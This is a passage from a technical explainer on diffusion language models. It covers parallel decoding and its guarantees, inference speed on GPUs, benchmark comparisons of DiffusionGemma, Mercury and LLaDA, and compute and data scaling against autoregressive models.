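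A Parallel Language Model (PLM) replaces the random numbers with codes, each one of 512 fixed vectors. The network serves as both encoder and decoder, with almost all of its weights shared between the two modes. As an encoder, it is an ordinary autoregressive model that predicts each token of a training text. The program then divides the 512 codes among the likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities and randomly picks one of the codes assigned to the actual token. As a decoder, the network receives the codes for a block of 16 tokens and has to recover all 16 tokens in one pass. To write new text, the program draws the codes completely at random.

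The training loss is an upper bound on minus the log-probability of the text:

−log p(text) ≤ average over codes of Σ −log p(xᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ) + Σ −log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is a token, uᵢ is its code, p is the decoder and q is the encoder. The left-hand sum measures how badly the decoder recovers the text from its codes. The right-hand sum is the ordinary next-token loss. It appears in the bound because the encoder assigns a token with probability q a share q of the codes, so a random code falls in that share with probability q. If "San" has a probability of 0.5, the encoder assigns it 256 codes, and drawing one of them adds −log 0.5, or one bit, to the right-hand sum. With a perfect decoder, the left-hand sum is zero and the bound equals the loss of the autoregressive encoder.

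Draxler and colleagues trained PLMs with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, the encoder's loss was 2.235, compared with 2.206 for an autoregressive model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the encoder's perplexity was about 3 per cent higher. Given codes for a real continuation, the decoder recovered an average of 2.54 tokens before its first mistake. The first token was counted as correct because the encoder can supply it.

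In a test at 150 million parameters, the decoder recovered 1.85 tokens with informative codes and 1.46 with the same code at every position. This comparison somewhat overstates the codes' contribution, because a decoder without them has to guess which of several plausible texts is the actual one. Recovery improves slowly with scale. By the researchers' own fit, doubling the number of tokens recovered beyond the first would take about 25 times as many parameters and 25 times as much text.

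Because the decoder is imperfect, the program still checks the decoder's drafts with the encoder. It drafts and checks in one pass, as in Nemotron's one-pass self-speculation. Under an exact rule, the program accepts a drafted token only if the encoder would have produced the same token from the same code. Under a relaxed rule, it also accepts other tokens to which the encoder assigns a high enough probability. The main reported speedup, 2.3 to 5.7 times, comes from the relaxed rule.

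That headline figure is also based on questions answered per second, so shorter answers can raise it. The table instead compares tokens per second for the 1.3-billion-parameter version with the most decoder training and an autoregressive model with the same further training.

| Benchmark | Autoregressive score | PLM, exact rule | PLM, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.9% | 31.5%, 3.8 times as fast | 32.6%, 4.6 times |
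| MATH-500 | 7.4% | 8.0%, 2.8 times | 8.4%, 3.8 times |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 16.5%, 3.9 times | 17.7%, 4.6 times |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 48.2% | 46.2%, 1.8 times | 45.1%, 2.7 times |

Most of the speedup therefore remains under the exact rule. The higher scores on the first three tests are weaker evidence, since the researchers trained each model once and chose the version that did best on GSM8K. This PLM also took 2,701 GPU-hours to pretrain, compared with 1,436 for a version with less decoder training and 761 for the autoregressive model.

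On open-ended text, the relaxed rule reduces quality more than these scores suggest. The researchers had another language model compare continuations of web pages and converted the results to Elo ratings. A 1.3-billion-parameter PLM scored 1,055 with the exact rule and 920 with the relaxed one, while the autoregressive model scored 1,000. A gap of 135 points means the relaxed version would win about 31 per cent of comparisons against the exact one, counting ties as half a win.

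The same test included FS-DFM, a discrete model of similar size trained to write in a few steps. It scored 357 with one step and 641 with 16. The training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it suggests that few-step generation is still hard without a check.

### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Why the tokens agree | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding, including DFlash | The target model checks each draft | The target model's exact distribution |
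| Nemotron, self-speculation | The autoregressive mode checks each draft | The same output as greedy decoding in that mode |
| Nemotron, diffusion mode | The program accepts only confident predictions | An approximation |
| Flow map in one step | Every position depends on the same noise | Only the capacity to represent correlations |
| PLM, exact rule | Shared codes, then a check | The encoder's distribution, rounded to 512 codes |
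| PLM, relaxed rule | Shared codes, then a looser check | An approximation |

An exact guarantee means only that the output follows the checking model's distribution. If that model places Diego in Texas, speculative decoding will reproduce the mistake as often as the model would make it on its own. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. Nemotron's self-speculation should match its autoregressive mode, but the average accuracy of self-speculation was 0.8 points lower, which Fu and colleagues attribute to small numerical differences between processing one token and processing several.

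Checking also takes most of the remaining time. *DScale* (2026) profiled DFlash with Qwen3-8B while it served 16 requests at once on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip. The target model's checks took 83.3 per cent of the chip's computing time and drafting took 10.9 per cent. Even a drafter that took no time would therefore save only about a ninth of the total, unless the target model also accepted more of its tokens.

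## Is parallel generation faster, and what does it cost in quality?

A language model's speed is the number of finished tokens per forward pass divided by the time each pass takes. Diffusion finishes more tokens per pass, but each pass takes longer because the network processes a whole block instead of one position. Whether diffusion is faster overall depends mostly on how much of the chip's arithmetic capacity would otherwise go unused.

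### Why the chip waits for memory

To generate a token, a chip has to move the network's weights from memory to its arithmetic units. With one user, the chip uses each weight for a single token before fetching it again for the next, as *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) explains.

An autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, fills 16 gigabytes. According to *CDLM* (2025), an NVIDIA A100 can read 2,039 gigabytes per second and perform 311.9 trillion operations per second. For each token, reading the weights takes 7.85 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, a multiplication and an addition per weight, takes 0.05 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and making them faster would not raise the model's limit of about 127 tokens per second.

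Engineers measure this imbalance by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, which is 1 in this example. The chip's ridge point is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, about 153 operations per byte for the A100. A program whose arithmetic intensity is below the ridge point is memory-bound, and *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) gives its speed, in operations per second, as bandwidth times arithmetic intensity. A program above the ridge point is compute-bound, and only faster arithmetic speeds it up.

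A server can use the idle units by batching, or generating a token for each of several users in the same pass. With 32 users, the chip still needs 7.85 milliseconds to read the weights and only 1.6 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Total throughput rises to about 4,000 tokens per second, but each user gets no more than 127.

Batching also has a limit, because every user has a separate key-value cache. In the autoregressive model LLaMA-3-8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. With about 60 users at 2,000 tokens each, the caches are as large as the model's weights, and the chip has to read all of them in every pass. In the *CDLM* simulation, autoregressive decoding was still well below the ridge point with 128 users.

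A diffusion model instead uses the idle units to process more positions from the same text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a pass over 256 positions needs about 13 milliseconds of arithmetic, so it takes at least 1.7 times as long as a pass over one. If each pass finishes many more than two tokens on average, a single user gets the text sooner. Once the text is long enough, a model like LLaDA can exceed the ridge point with one user, because it keeps no cache and processes the prompt and the whole answer in every step. Batching then adds almost no throughput.

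### DiffusionGemma's speed

Google DeepMind timed DiffusionGemma on one H100, a newer NVIDIA chip, with 8-bit weights and a single request of 4,096 input and 1,024 output tokens. A denoising step took 13.56 milliseconds. At an average of 19.74 tokens per forward pass, the speed is

19.74 / 0.01356 s ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

The original Gemma 4 wrote 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 when it used multi-token prediction for drafting. DiffusionGemma was 7.1 times as fast as the original without drafting and 4.8 times as fast as the original with it.

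In GPU time alone, a step over 256 tokens took 3.2 times as long as a one-token step, which would imply a 6.2-times speedup. The overall speedup is higher because each step in both models also includes about a millisecond of other work, which makes up a larger share of a short step.

Much of the extra GPU time comes from the mixture-of-experts design. One token uses eight of the 128 experts in a layer, but the 256 tokens of a canvas use about 84, and the GPU has to fetch the weights of all of those experts. The mixture-of-experts layers took 4.3 times as long as in Gemma 4. Attention took four times as long, and sampling took 3.06 milliseconds instead of 0.56. Google DeepMind expects the corresponding layers to take less than twice as long in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

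The speed also varies with the task. With reasoning on, DiffusionGemma generated 1,866 tokens per second on school-level maths and 951 on competitive programming problems, where it needed more steps and produced longer outputs.

The comparison with drafting probably overstates DiffusionGemma's speed advantage. Gemma 4's multi-token prediction produced only 1.40 tokens per pass, while Google DeepMind puts the best speculative methods at three to six. DFlash, the diffusion drafter, made Qwen3-8B between 3.6 and 6.1 times as fast. If some drafter could make Gemma 4 four times as fast, it would reach about 800 tokens per second, and DiffusionGemma would be less than twice as fast. That speedup might be hard to achieve because Qwen3-8B is dense, whereas Gemma 4 has to fetch more experts to check several drafted tokens.

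### Busy servers

DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions to finish about 20 tokens, or roughly 13 positions per finished token. This extra work adds little time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Once a server has enough users to keep those units busy, the extra work takes computing capacity away from other users.

In Google DeepMind's tests with few users, DiffusionGemma was faster per user and had higher total throughput than the autoregressive models. The autoregressive models overtook it in total throughput at around 32 concurrent requests. This crossover point could change, because the researchers had not tuned the software for more than one request at a time. They expect a large gain at higher loads from a simple change to the sampler, which currently processes all 262,000 vocabulary entries at every position.

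Long contexts might move the crossover further in DiffusionGemma's favour. The model reads the cache once per pass, which is about one-twentieth as often per finished token as Gemma 4. That could matter for agents, which often work with long histories, but Google DeepMind has not tested this under realistic traffic.

For now, Google recommends the model for local use and for servers with few simultaneous requests. The company's announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), warns that the model can cost more to serve than an autoregressive model in a busy data centre. Apple's Macs may also not get the same speedup, it says, because their chips have less arithmetic capacity relative to memory bandwidth.

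### What the speed costs in accuracy

DiffusionGemma's weights can also generate one token at a time with causal attention, which allows a three-way comparison. The scores below are percentages, measured with reasoning on. The output length is an average over seven benchmarks, including the first three in the table.

| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode | Same weights, one token at a time | Original Gemma 4 |
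|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (contest maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Average output in tokens | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

Generating one token at a time with the same weights, instead of by diffusion, recovers 15.1 of the 19.2 points lost on AIME and 6.6 of the 9.1 lost on GPQA, but less than a third of the loss on LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. The remaining loss must come from changes the conversion made to the weights, since both autoregressive columns use the same kind of decoding. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 15.1 points recovered there equal between four and five problems, and the 4.1 points still lost equal about one.

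The two modes also differ in attention pattern, sampler and output length, so the gap between them can't be attributed to choosing tokens in parallel alone. Without reasoning, when the outputs are much shorter, the gap on AIME falls from 15.1 points to 6.7, and diffusion mode scores higher on LiveCodeBench, 60.6 to 58.3. Small errors may do more damage over a long chain of reasoning, or diffusion mode may cut the reasoning too short.

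The gap between the converted weights and the original likewise has several likely causes, according to Google DeepMind: the model had no diffusion pretraining of its own, the fine-tuning was short because compute was limited, the last training stage aimed at very low latency, and the data and architecture had been chosen for an autoregressive model. The converted model also writes shorter outputs.

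Running more steps doesn't recover the lost accuracy. After the last training stage, performance improved up to 48 steps per canvas and then levelled off. That stage raised the average score on GPQA and LiveCodeBench by 10 points, so it can't explain the whole loss. Measuring how much quality diffusion itself loses would require training both kinds of model from scratch on the same data, with similar effort spent on each.

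The time a good answer takes is a more practical measure for users. DiffusionGemma finishes an average answer on the seven benchmarks in about three seconds. Gemma 4, at 303 tokens per second, needs about 24 seconds with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it writes only 1,816 tokens, which takes about six seconds. It still beats DiffusionGemma with reasoning on in 17 of the 20 benchmarks that Google DeepMind reports, including all four in the table, with scores of 80.0, 73.7, 72.6 and 82.6. DiffusionGemma therefore looks about twice as fast as Gemma 4 at comparable quality, rather than five or seven times as fast.

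### Older open models and the price of fewer steps

The first large open diffusion models were often slower than autoregressive ones. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025) compared LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B. They first ran LLaDA with one step per output token, a common setting at the time. Generating text in blocks with an approximate cache made LLaDA two to three times as fast, but it was still slower than LLaMA.

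LLaDA also gained less from batching. With prompts of 128 tokens, LLaMA's throughput kept growing up to 16 users, while LLaDA's levelled off at about eight and stayed much lower. Using fewer steps raised LLaDA's peak throughput almost proportionally. The table shows how this affected accuracy without retraining or a confidence rule to decide how many tokens to accept. Each answer had 128 tokens, in blocks of 32.

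| Steps | Tokens per step | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 73.6% | 35.4% |
| 64 | 2 | 70.6% | 32.3% |
| 32 | 4 | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 29.7% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 32 | 6.1% | 3.7% |

At four tokens per step, LLaDA lost half its programming score, while DiffusionGemma averages about 20 tokens per pass with far smaller losses. DiffusionGemma has other advantages, including being newer and larger, but its training for few steps and its adaptive sampler both directly address the quality loss shown in this table.

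Bertolani and colleagues found the same weakness in code in a 2026 study of eight diffusion models. For LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, programming scores kept rising almost in proportion to the number of steps, up to one step per token. Maths scores improved more slowly beyond one step for every four tokens.

In their measurements, answering GSM8K questions took LLaDA about 25,358 trillion operations, against 19.5 trillion for Qwen3-8B, a factor of 1,300. Nearly all of this gap comes from the settings, since LLaDA's total equals about 1,000 passes over the whole sequence with no cache. Fast-dLLM v2, a 7-billion-parameter block diffusion model, needed only 33.4 trillion. Its best GSM8K score was 83.4 per cent, against 87.4 for Qwen3-8B. On programming tests, it did better on HumanEval, at 69.5 against 63.4, and worse on MBPP, at 49.0 against 64.8.

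Better decoding and training have since greatly reduced the quality lost by using fewer steps. 张 (2026), in *上海交大邓志杰：扩散语言模型，怎样才能又快又好*, reports several examples from a talk by Deng Zhijie of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Accepting tokens by confidence and reusing an approximate cache raised a LLaDA model's speed on GSM8K from 6.7 to 54.4 tokens per second, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 78.5 per cent. Deng's group also trained LLaDA2.1-mini to make its early predictions match its own later ones. This raised its average output from 6.94 to 9.08 tokens per pass and its average score on four tasks from 85.57 to 86.41. On two NVIDIA H20 chips, the model generated more than 1,200 tokens per second for a single user.

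### Mercury and the commercial models

Inception, a Californian start-up, launched Mercury in February 2025. In *The Next Step for dLLMs*, its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, describes Mercury as the first commercially available diffusion language model. Google DeepMind presented an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, the same year, and DiffusionGemma builds on that research.

Mercury 2 followed in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, it generates 1,009 tokens per second on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and finishes a whole response in 1.7 seconds. Claude Haiku 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, takes 23.4 seconds, and Gemini 3 Flash takes 14.4. Google DeepMind later tested it alongside its own model and LLaDA 2.1 Flash, an open diffusion model with 100 billion parameters.

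| | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | Tokens per second | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 | One H100, 8-bit |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 | Public online service |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 | Eight B200s, 16-bit |

The speeds are hard to compare because an online service may be handling many users at once, and because 8-bit weights alone typically make a model about 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit weights. DiffusionGemma's 1,479 is an average over the seven benchmarks, so it differs slightly from the 1,456 in the worked calculation. Some of LLaDA's scores are also suspicious. It solved 80 per cent of contest problems, so it should have solved more than 45.0 per cent of the school-level problems in GSM8K. The low score may be due to the answer format or to the fast mode in which Google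 DeepMind ran the model.

Mercury 2's scores show that a diffusion model can be both fast and strong at reasoning. It outscored the original Gemma 4 on AIME and LiveCodeBench, though not on GPQA. Inception has not published the model's size, so these results are weak evidence of how well diffusion uses a given number of parameters.

Mercury 3, released on 19 October 2026, is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens per second, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's and Anthropic's small, fast models, on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times as fast. The size comparison counts total parameters. If Mercury 3 is a mixture of experts, the number active for each token may have grown much less, which would help explain why the larger model is no slower.

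*Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) gives Mercury 3's price as $0.70 per million output tokens, halved at launch, which undercuts both rivals. That is a reason not to assume diffusion is inherently expensive to serve, but price is only weak evidence of cost, especially for a young company trying to win customers.

Businesses already use these models where delays matter. Ermon mentions search, voice and coding products in *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, and Microsoft offers Mercury 2 through its Azure catalogue, where Inception's *Mercury-2* entry describes it as ready for production. Octen AI, a Mercury 3 customer that builds search for smart glasses, reports a median generation time of 0.9 seconds. The Mercury models compete with small, fast models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not announced a flagship model that generates text by diffusion, and Google still recommends the standard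 Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, September 2026) presents Uno, which speeds up an autoregressive model without lowering its quality. Uno adds a small set of diffusion weights that produce several tokens at once, and its sampler preserves the original model's output distribution. It runs up to three times as fast as its base model, even at the largest batch size the chip can hold. Parallel generation can therefore help even when there are many users, which fits the *CDLM* simulation, where large batches still left arithmetic capacity unused. With 8 billion parameters, Uno also beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every benchmark tested in tool use, coding and long-context reasoning, though some of that lead may come from a better base model. For a single user, Uno's threefold speedup is well below the sevenfold speedup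 that DiffusionGemma achieves over Gemma 4 by accepting lower scores.

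## Do diffusion models learn as well from the same compute and data?

Researchers have often trained small autoregressive and diffusion models from scratch on the same text with the same compute. Autoregressive models learn more from the same compute when trained on text they haven't seen before, though estimates of the gap have shrunk since 2023. When text is scarce and the models go over it many times, diffusion models eventually do better.

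### How large is the compute gap?

Most of these studies use the same method. The researchers fix a budget of arithmetic operations and train models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run costs the same. The best of these runs shows the lowest loss that the budget can buy. Repeating this for several budgets gives a curve close to a power law:

lowest loss = a × compute^(−α)

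The compute multiple is how many times more compute a diffusion model needs to reach the same loss as an autoregressive one.

Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, measured the 64-fold gap that may have discouraged work on continuous diffusion. They compared Plaid with autoregressive models at budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Both improved at almost the same rate as the budgets grew, so the gap stayed about the same. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Plaid model on 314 billion tokens. It beat the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on six collections of test text, but lost to the 345-million-parameter version on all six.

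*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that masked diffusion models needed 16 times as much compute as next-token models to reach the same loss, at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Again, the loss of both kinds of model fell at similar rates as compute grew. Later studies show that the multiple depends on the model's design and on how researchers score it, although people often quote 16 as a property of diffusion in general.

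Two studies disagree about how to divide a diffusion model's compute between model size and training text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends a smaller model and two to five times as much text as for an autoregressive model with the same compute. But von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues found in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) that as compute increases, the best model size grows faster than the best amount of text, so large diffusion models would need relatively little data. They tuned the learning rate and batch size over 510 runs, while the 2024 study had kept both fixed. Differences in settings and training text may explain the disagreement.

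The same two studies differ on the type of noise. The first reports that masked diffusion beats uniform diffusion at scale. Von Rütte and colleagues found that uniform diffusion's loss was 3.2 per cent higher than masked diffusion's at 10¹⁸ operations but 1.7 per cent higher at 10²¹, so it might catch up. Their largest model, a uniform one with 10 billion parameters, followed the same trend as DeepSeek's autoregressive models. This is weak evidence that diffusion has caught up with autoregression, because the two groups used different text and tokenisers, and von Rütte and colleagues note that their loss is not directly comparable.

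Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reproduced the finding that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much compute as autoregression. They lowered the multiple to 14 by dropping the factor 1/t from the training loss, which made the training signal less noisy. Uniform diffusion needed 23 times as much compute as autoregression. Eso-LM, which can use a key-value cache because it applies causal attention to shuffled tokens, needed 32 times as much.

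They also trained one model of each kind with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. The autoregressive model won all six multiple-choice tests, some by a wide margin. But after further training on school-level maths, the uniform model solved 65.8 per cent of GSM8K, the autoregressive model 62.9 and the masked model 58.8. All three wrote one token at a time from left to right. The uniform model's lead of 2.9 points on 1,319 problems could be chance, but the result shows that a model with a clearly worse loss can keep up on a particular task.

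### How much of the gap comes from the measurement?

In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to separate how much of the gap comes from design and how much from measurement. Earlier studies had compared the exact loss of autoregressive models with an upper bound on the loss of diffusion models. For masked diffusion, this bound averages over random orders of filling the blanks, although programs usually fill the blank with the most confident prediction first.

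Wang and colleagues calculated the exact probability of a text under that confidence rule. At each step, the rule selected a blank, and they recorded the network's probability for the true token there, filled in that token and ran the network again. The choice of blank depends only on the tokens already visible, so multiplying the recorded probabilities gives a proper probability for the whole text.

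In the earlier example, an imperfect model gives "San Diego" a probability of 0.5 from left to right and 0.2 from right to left, and the bound is 1.151 nats. If the confidence rule starts with the first blank, the exact loss is only 0.693 nats.

The table shows the compute multiples by both measures at a budget of 10²⁰ operations.

| Design | Using the bound | Using the exact loss |
|---|---|---|
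| Masked diffusion over the whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 32 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 16 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 8 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 4 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Measuring by the exact loss instead of the bound lowers the first multiple from 17.8 to 12.8 for the same models. Switching to block diffusion with blocks of 32 cuts the multiple by a quarter under the exact loss but barely reduces it under the bound.

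The encoder-decoder design helps by reducing the compute needed for training. Ordinary block diffusion runs both a clean and a damaged copy of the text through the full network, which roughly doubles the compute per step. The encoder-decoder version uses some layers for the clean text and the rest for the damaged blocks. For blocks of 32 tokens, the model learns best with about three quarters of the layers in the decoder, but a smaller decoder would generate text faster because the decoder runs at every denoising step.

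Smaller blocks close the gap partly by making the model more autoregressive. The exact loss also assumes that the program fills one blank at a time, so it doesn't include errors from parallel decoding.

The multiples are large partly because loss falls slowly with compute. In these experiments, doubling the compute lowers an autoregressive model's loss by only about 4 per cent. The difference in loss is still substantial, though. At 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the encoder-decoder model with blocks of 32 had a loss 0.297 nats per token higher than the autoregressive model's, or about 35 per cent higher perplexity. Continuous diffusion has also improved since Plaid. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that puts the multiple for newer models at 20.

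### Why filling blanks is harder to learn

A masked model has to learn to predict any token from any subset of the others. For a text of L tokens, there are L × 2^(L − 1) such prediction problems, while an autoregressive model has only L.

Block diffusion limits this growth because the tokens in earlier blocks are always visible. A block of four tokens has 32 prediction problems, a block of eight has 1,024, and a block of 32 has about 69 billion. The compute multiple rises much more slowly, from 3.0 to 7.8, presumably because what the network learns from one pattern of blanks helps it with many others.

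A network with limited size and training has to use some of its capacity for predictions that are rarely useful for writing, such as guessing a word from a few others scattered across a page.

The number of patterns is only part of the explanation, since models also learn more slowly from a single shuffled order. When Xue and colleagues shuffled tokens only within blocks, models learned faster than with a full shuffle but slower than with the natural order. Some of the benefit of block diffusion therefore probably comes from restoring the text's natural order.

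Uniform diffusion is even harder, because the network has to identify which tokens are wrong as well as replace them. Von Rütte and colleagues suggest that this harder task requires a larger network, which would explain why the gap between uniform and masked diffusion shrinks with scale.

### LLaDA and its successors

The scaling studies mostly use small models, so it is important to check their findings on larger ones. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 2.3 trillion tokens, which took 130,000 GPU hours on NVIDIA H800s. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* describes LLaDA's accuracy as comparable to that of LLaMA-3 8B on 15 standard tasks. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extended the family to 100 billion parameters, but size alone doesn't show how efficiently a model learns.

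iLLaDA is a more informative case. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*) trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, keeping LLaDA's masked training and roughly its size. The table compares iLLaDA with LLaDA and with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model. The base models have had no instruction tuning, and all scores are percentages.

| | LLaDA 8B | iLLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
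|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 12 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Base: average of eight tests | 51.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Base: ARC-Challenge (school science) | 45.9 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| Base: HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Instruction-tuned: average of seven tests | 54.5 | 67.1 | 77.1 |
| Instruction-tuned: MATH (contest maths) | 42.2 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| Instruction-tuned: HumanEval | 49.4 | 65.9 | 84.8 |

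The two base models perform about equally well. iLLaDA has the higher average, but without ARC-Challenge Qwen2.5 would lead by 65.0 to 64.4. Each model scores higher on four of the eight tests, and Qwen2.5's four include both programming tests and contest maths.

After instruction tuning, iLLaDA is 10 points behind Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 received. Their explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it, and Qwen2.5 was already ahead in programming before instruction tuning.

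iLLaDA's base scores seem hard to reconcile with a compute multiple of 12.8. It matched a model of similar size with a third less text, so it used less compute, not more. The comparison isn't controlled, though. The two models learned from different text, and iLLaDA's may have been better. The scaling laws also compare models at the best size for their budget, which for autoregressive models is usually about 20 tokens per parameter. iLLaDA used about 1,700 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5 even more. That far beyond the optimum, extra text may do little for an autoregressive model while a diffusion model is still catching up. Nobody can tell from these scores which explanation is right. iLLaDA also used about 5,000 times the budget at which Wang and colleagues measured their multiples.

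Converting an existing model takes much less diffusion training than starting from scratch. Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights, averaged 61.4 per cent on the same eight base tests after 0.6 trillion tokens of diffusion training.

### When the text runs out

The compute multiples apply to models that see each text about once. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the supply of text is fixed. They trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 autoregressive ones, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text. Some runs lasted 800 epochs, or full passes through the training text.

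The autoregressive models were ahead at first, but with more epochs they began to overfit, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had trained for 50 epochs and the best diffusion model for 500. The diffusion models ended with a lower loss at all three data sizes. The comparison probably understates their advantage, because it used an upper bound on the diffusion models' loss and training settings originally tuned for autoregressive models.

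Prabhudesai and colleagues summarise the value of repetition with a formula. For U different tokens and E epochs, the training is worth about as much as

U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))]

tokens of fresh text. The constant R measures how long repetition remains useful. It is about 15 for autoregressive models and 500 for diffusion models. A hundred epochs are therefore worth about 16 epochs of fresh text to an autoregressive model and about 91 to a diffusion model.

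The crossover comes later for larger collections of text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), every model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 96 billion tokens in total, but the number of unique tokens ranged from 0.5 to 96 billion. Diffusion overtook autoregression only with no more than about 1.5 billion unique tokens, or at least 64 epochs. Repeating 10 billion tokens about ten times harmed the autoregressive model only mildly.

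Large language models train on trillions of tokens and usually don't repeat them nearly that often, so the advantage doesn't yet matter much for them. It could matter in fields with little text or in later stages of training. iLLaDA, for example, generally kept improving over 12 epochs of instruction tuning on 25 billion tokens.

Diffusion models probably have this advantage because the blanks keep changing, so a model can't simply memorise one answer per position. If so, an autoregressive model should benefit from similar variety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with a 150-million-parameter autoregressive model and 75 million tokens. They altered the training examples but always measured the loss on ordinary next-token prediction.

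| Change to the training examples | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Move a middle section to the end of half the texts | 3.947 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Reverse half the texts | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token two to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |

Combining a low rate of random replacement with reversed texts and more distant targets lowered the loss to 3.805, reducing perplexity from 55.4 to 44.9. Larger changes to the task helped less. Moving the middle section to the end didn't delay overfitting, and choosing evenly among targets one to five places ahead gave no improvement.

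These gains show that much of the overfitting comes from training repeatedly on identical prediction problems, which developers can vary without giving up next-token prediction. But Chen and colleagues measured the gains against plain autoregressive training, so the results don't show that the altered models match diffusion.

### Scoring samples with another model

Exact losses are slow to compute for most diffusion models, and different types of diffusion have different bounds on the loss. If the bound is smaller for masked diffusion than for uniform diffusion, the masked model might be better, or its bound might only be tighter. Researchers often instead use generative perplexity, which measures how predictable a model's samples are to an existing autoregressive model.

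Dull text tends to get a lower, and therefore better, generative perplexity. Suppose the scoring model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and ten others 0.05 each. A program that samples from these probabilities gets a generative perplexity of 6.3. A program that always picks the most probable token gets 2, a far better score, although it writes the same thing every time.

Low numerical precision in the sampler can accidentally reduce the variety of the text, so Sahoo and colleagues sampled with 64-bit numbers and measured the samples' diversity by their entropy. In their tests, autoregressive models produced the best text but were slowest. Uniform diffusion had the best scores at most speeds above 200 tokens per second, despite its compute multiple of 23. Its samples were also slightly less diverse, which may explain some of its lead.

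Plotting generative perplexity against entropy across a range of sampler settings shows such trade-offs, and Dieleman recommends work along these lines in *Continuous diffusion language models*. The score still depends on the biases and weaknesses of the autoregressive model used to score the samples. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what people want from a language model.

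### Reinforcement learning without exact probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a language model typically writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores them. Training then makes the good answers more probable and the bad ones less so. The usual methods require the probability of each answer, but computing it is rarely feasible for a diffusion model.

Kuleshov and colleagues describe two ways around this. The first, diffu-GRPO, uses a mean-field approximation, which treats the tokens of an answer as independent and adds up their separate log-probabilities. This takes little compute but ignores how the tokens depend on each other. If both blanks in the two-city example are masked, "San York" gets the same estimated probability as "San Diego", 0.25. A reward for "San Diego" then makes "San" and "Diego" each more likely, but doesn't directly train the model to produce them together.

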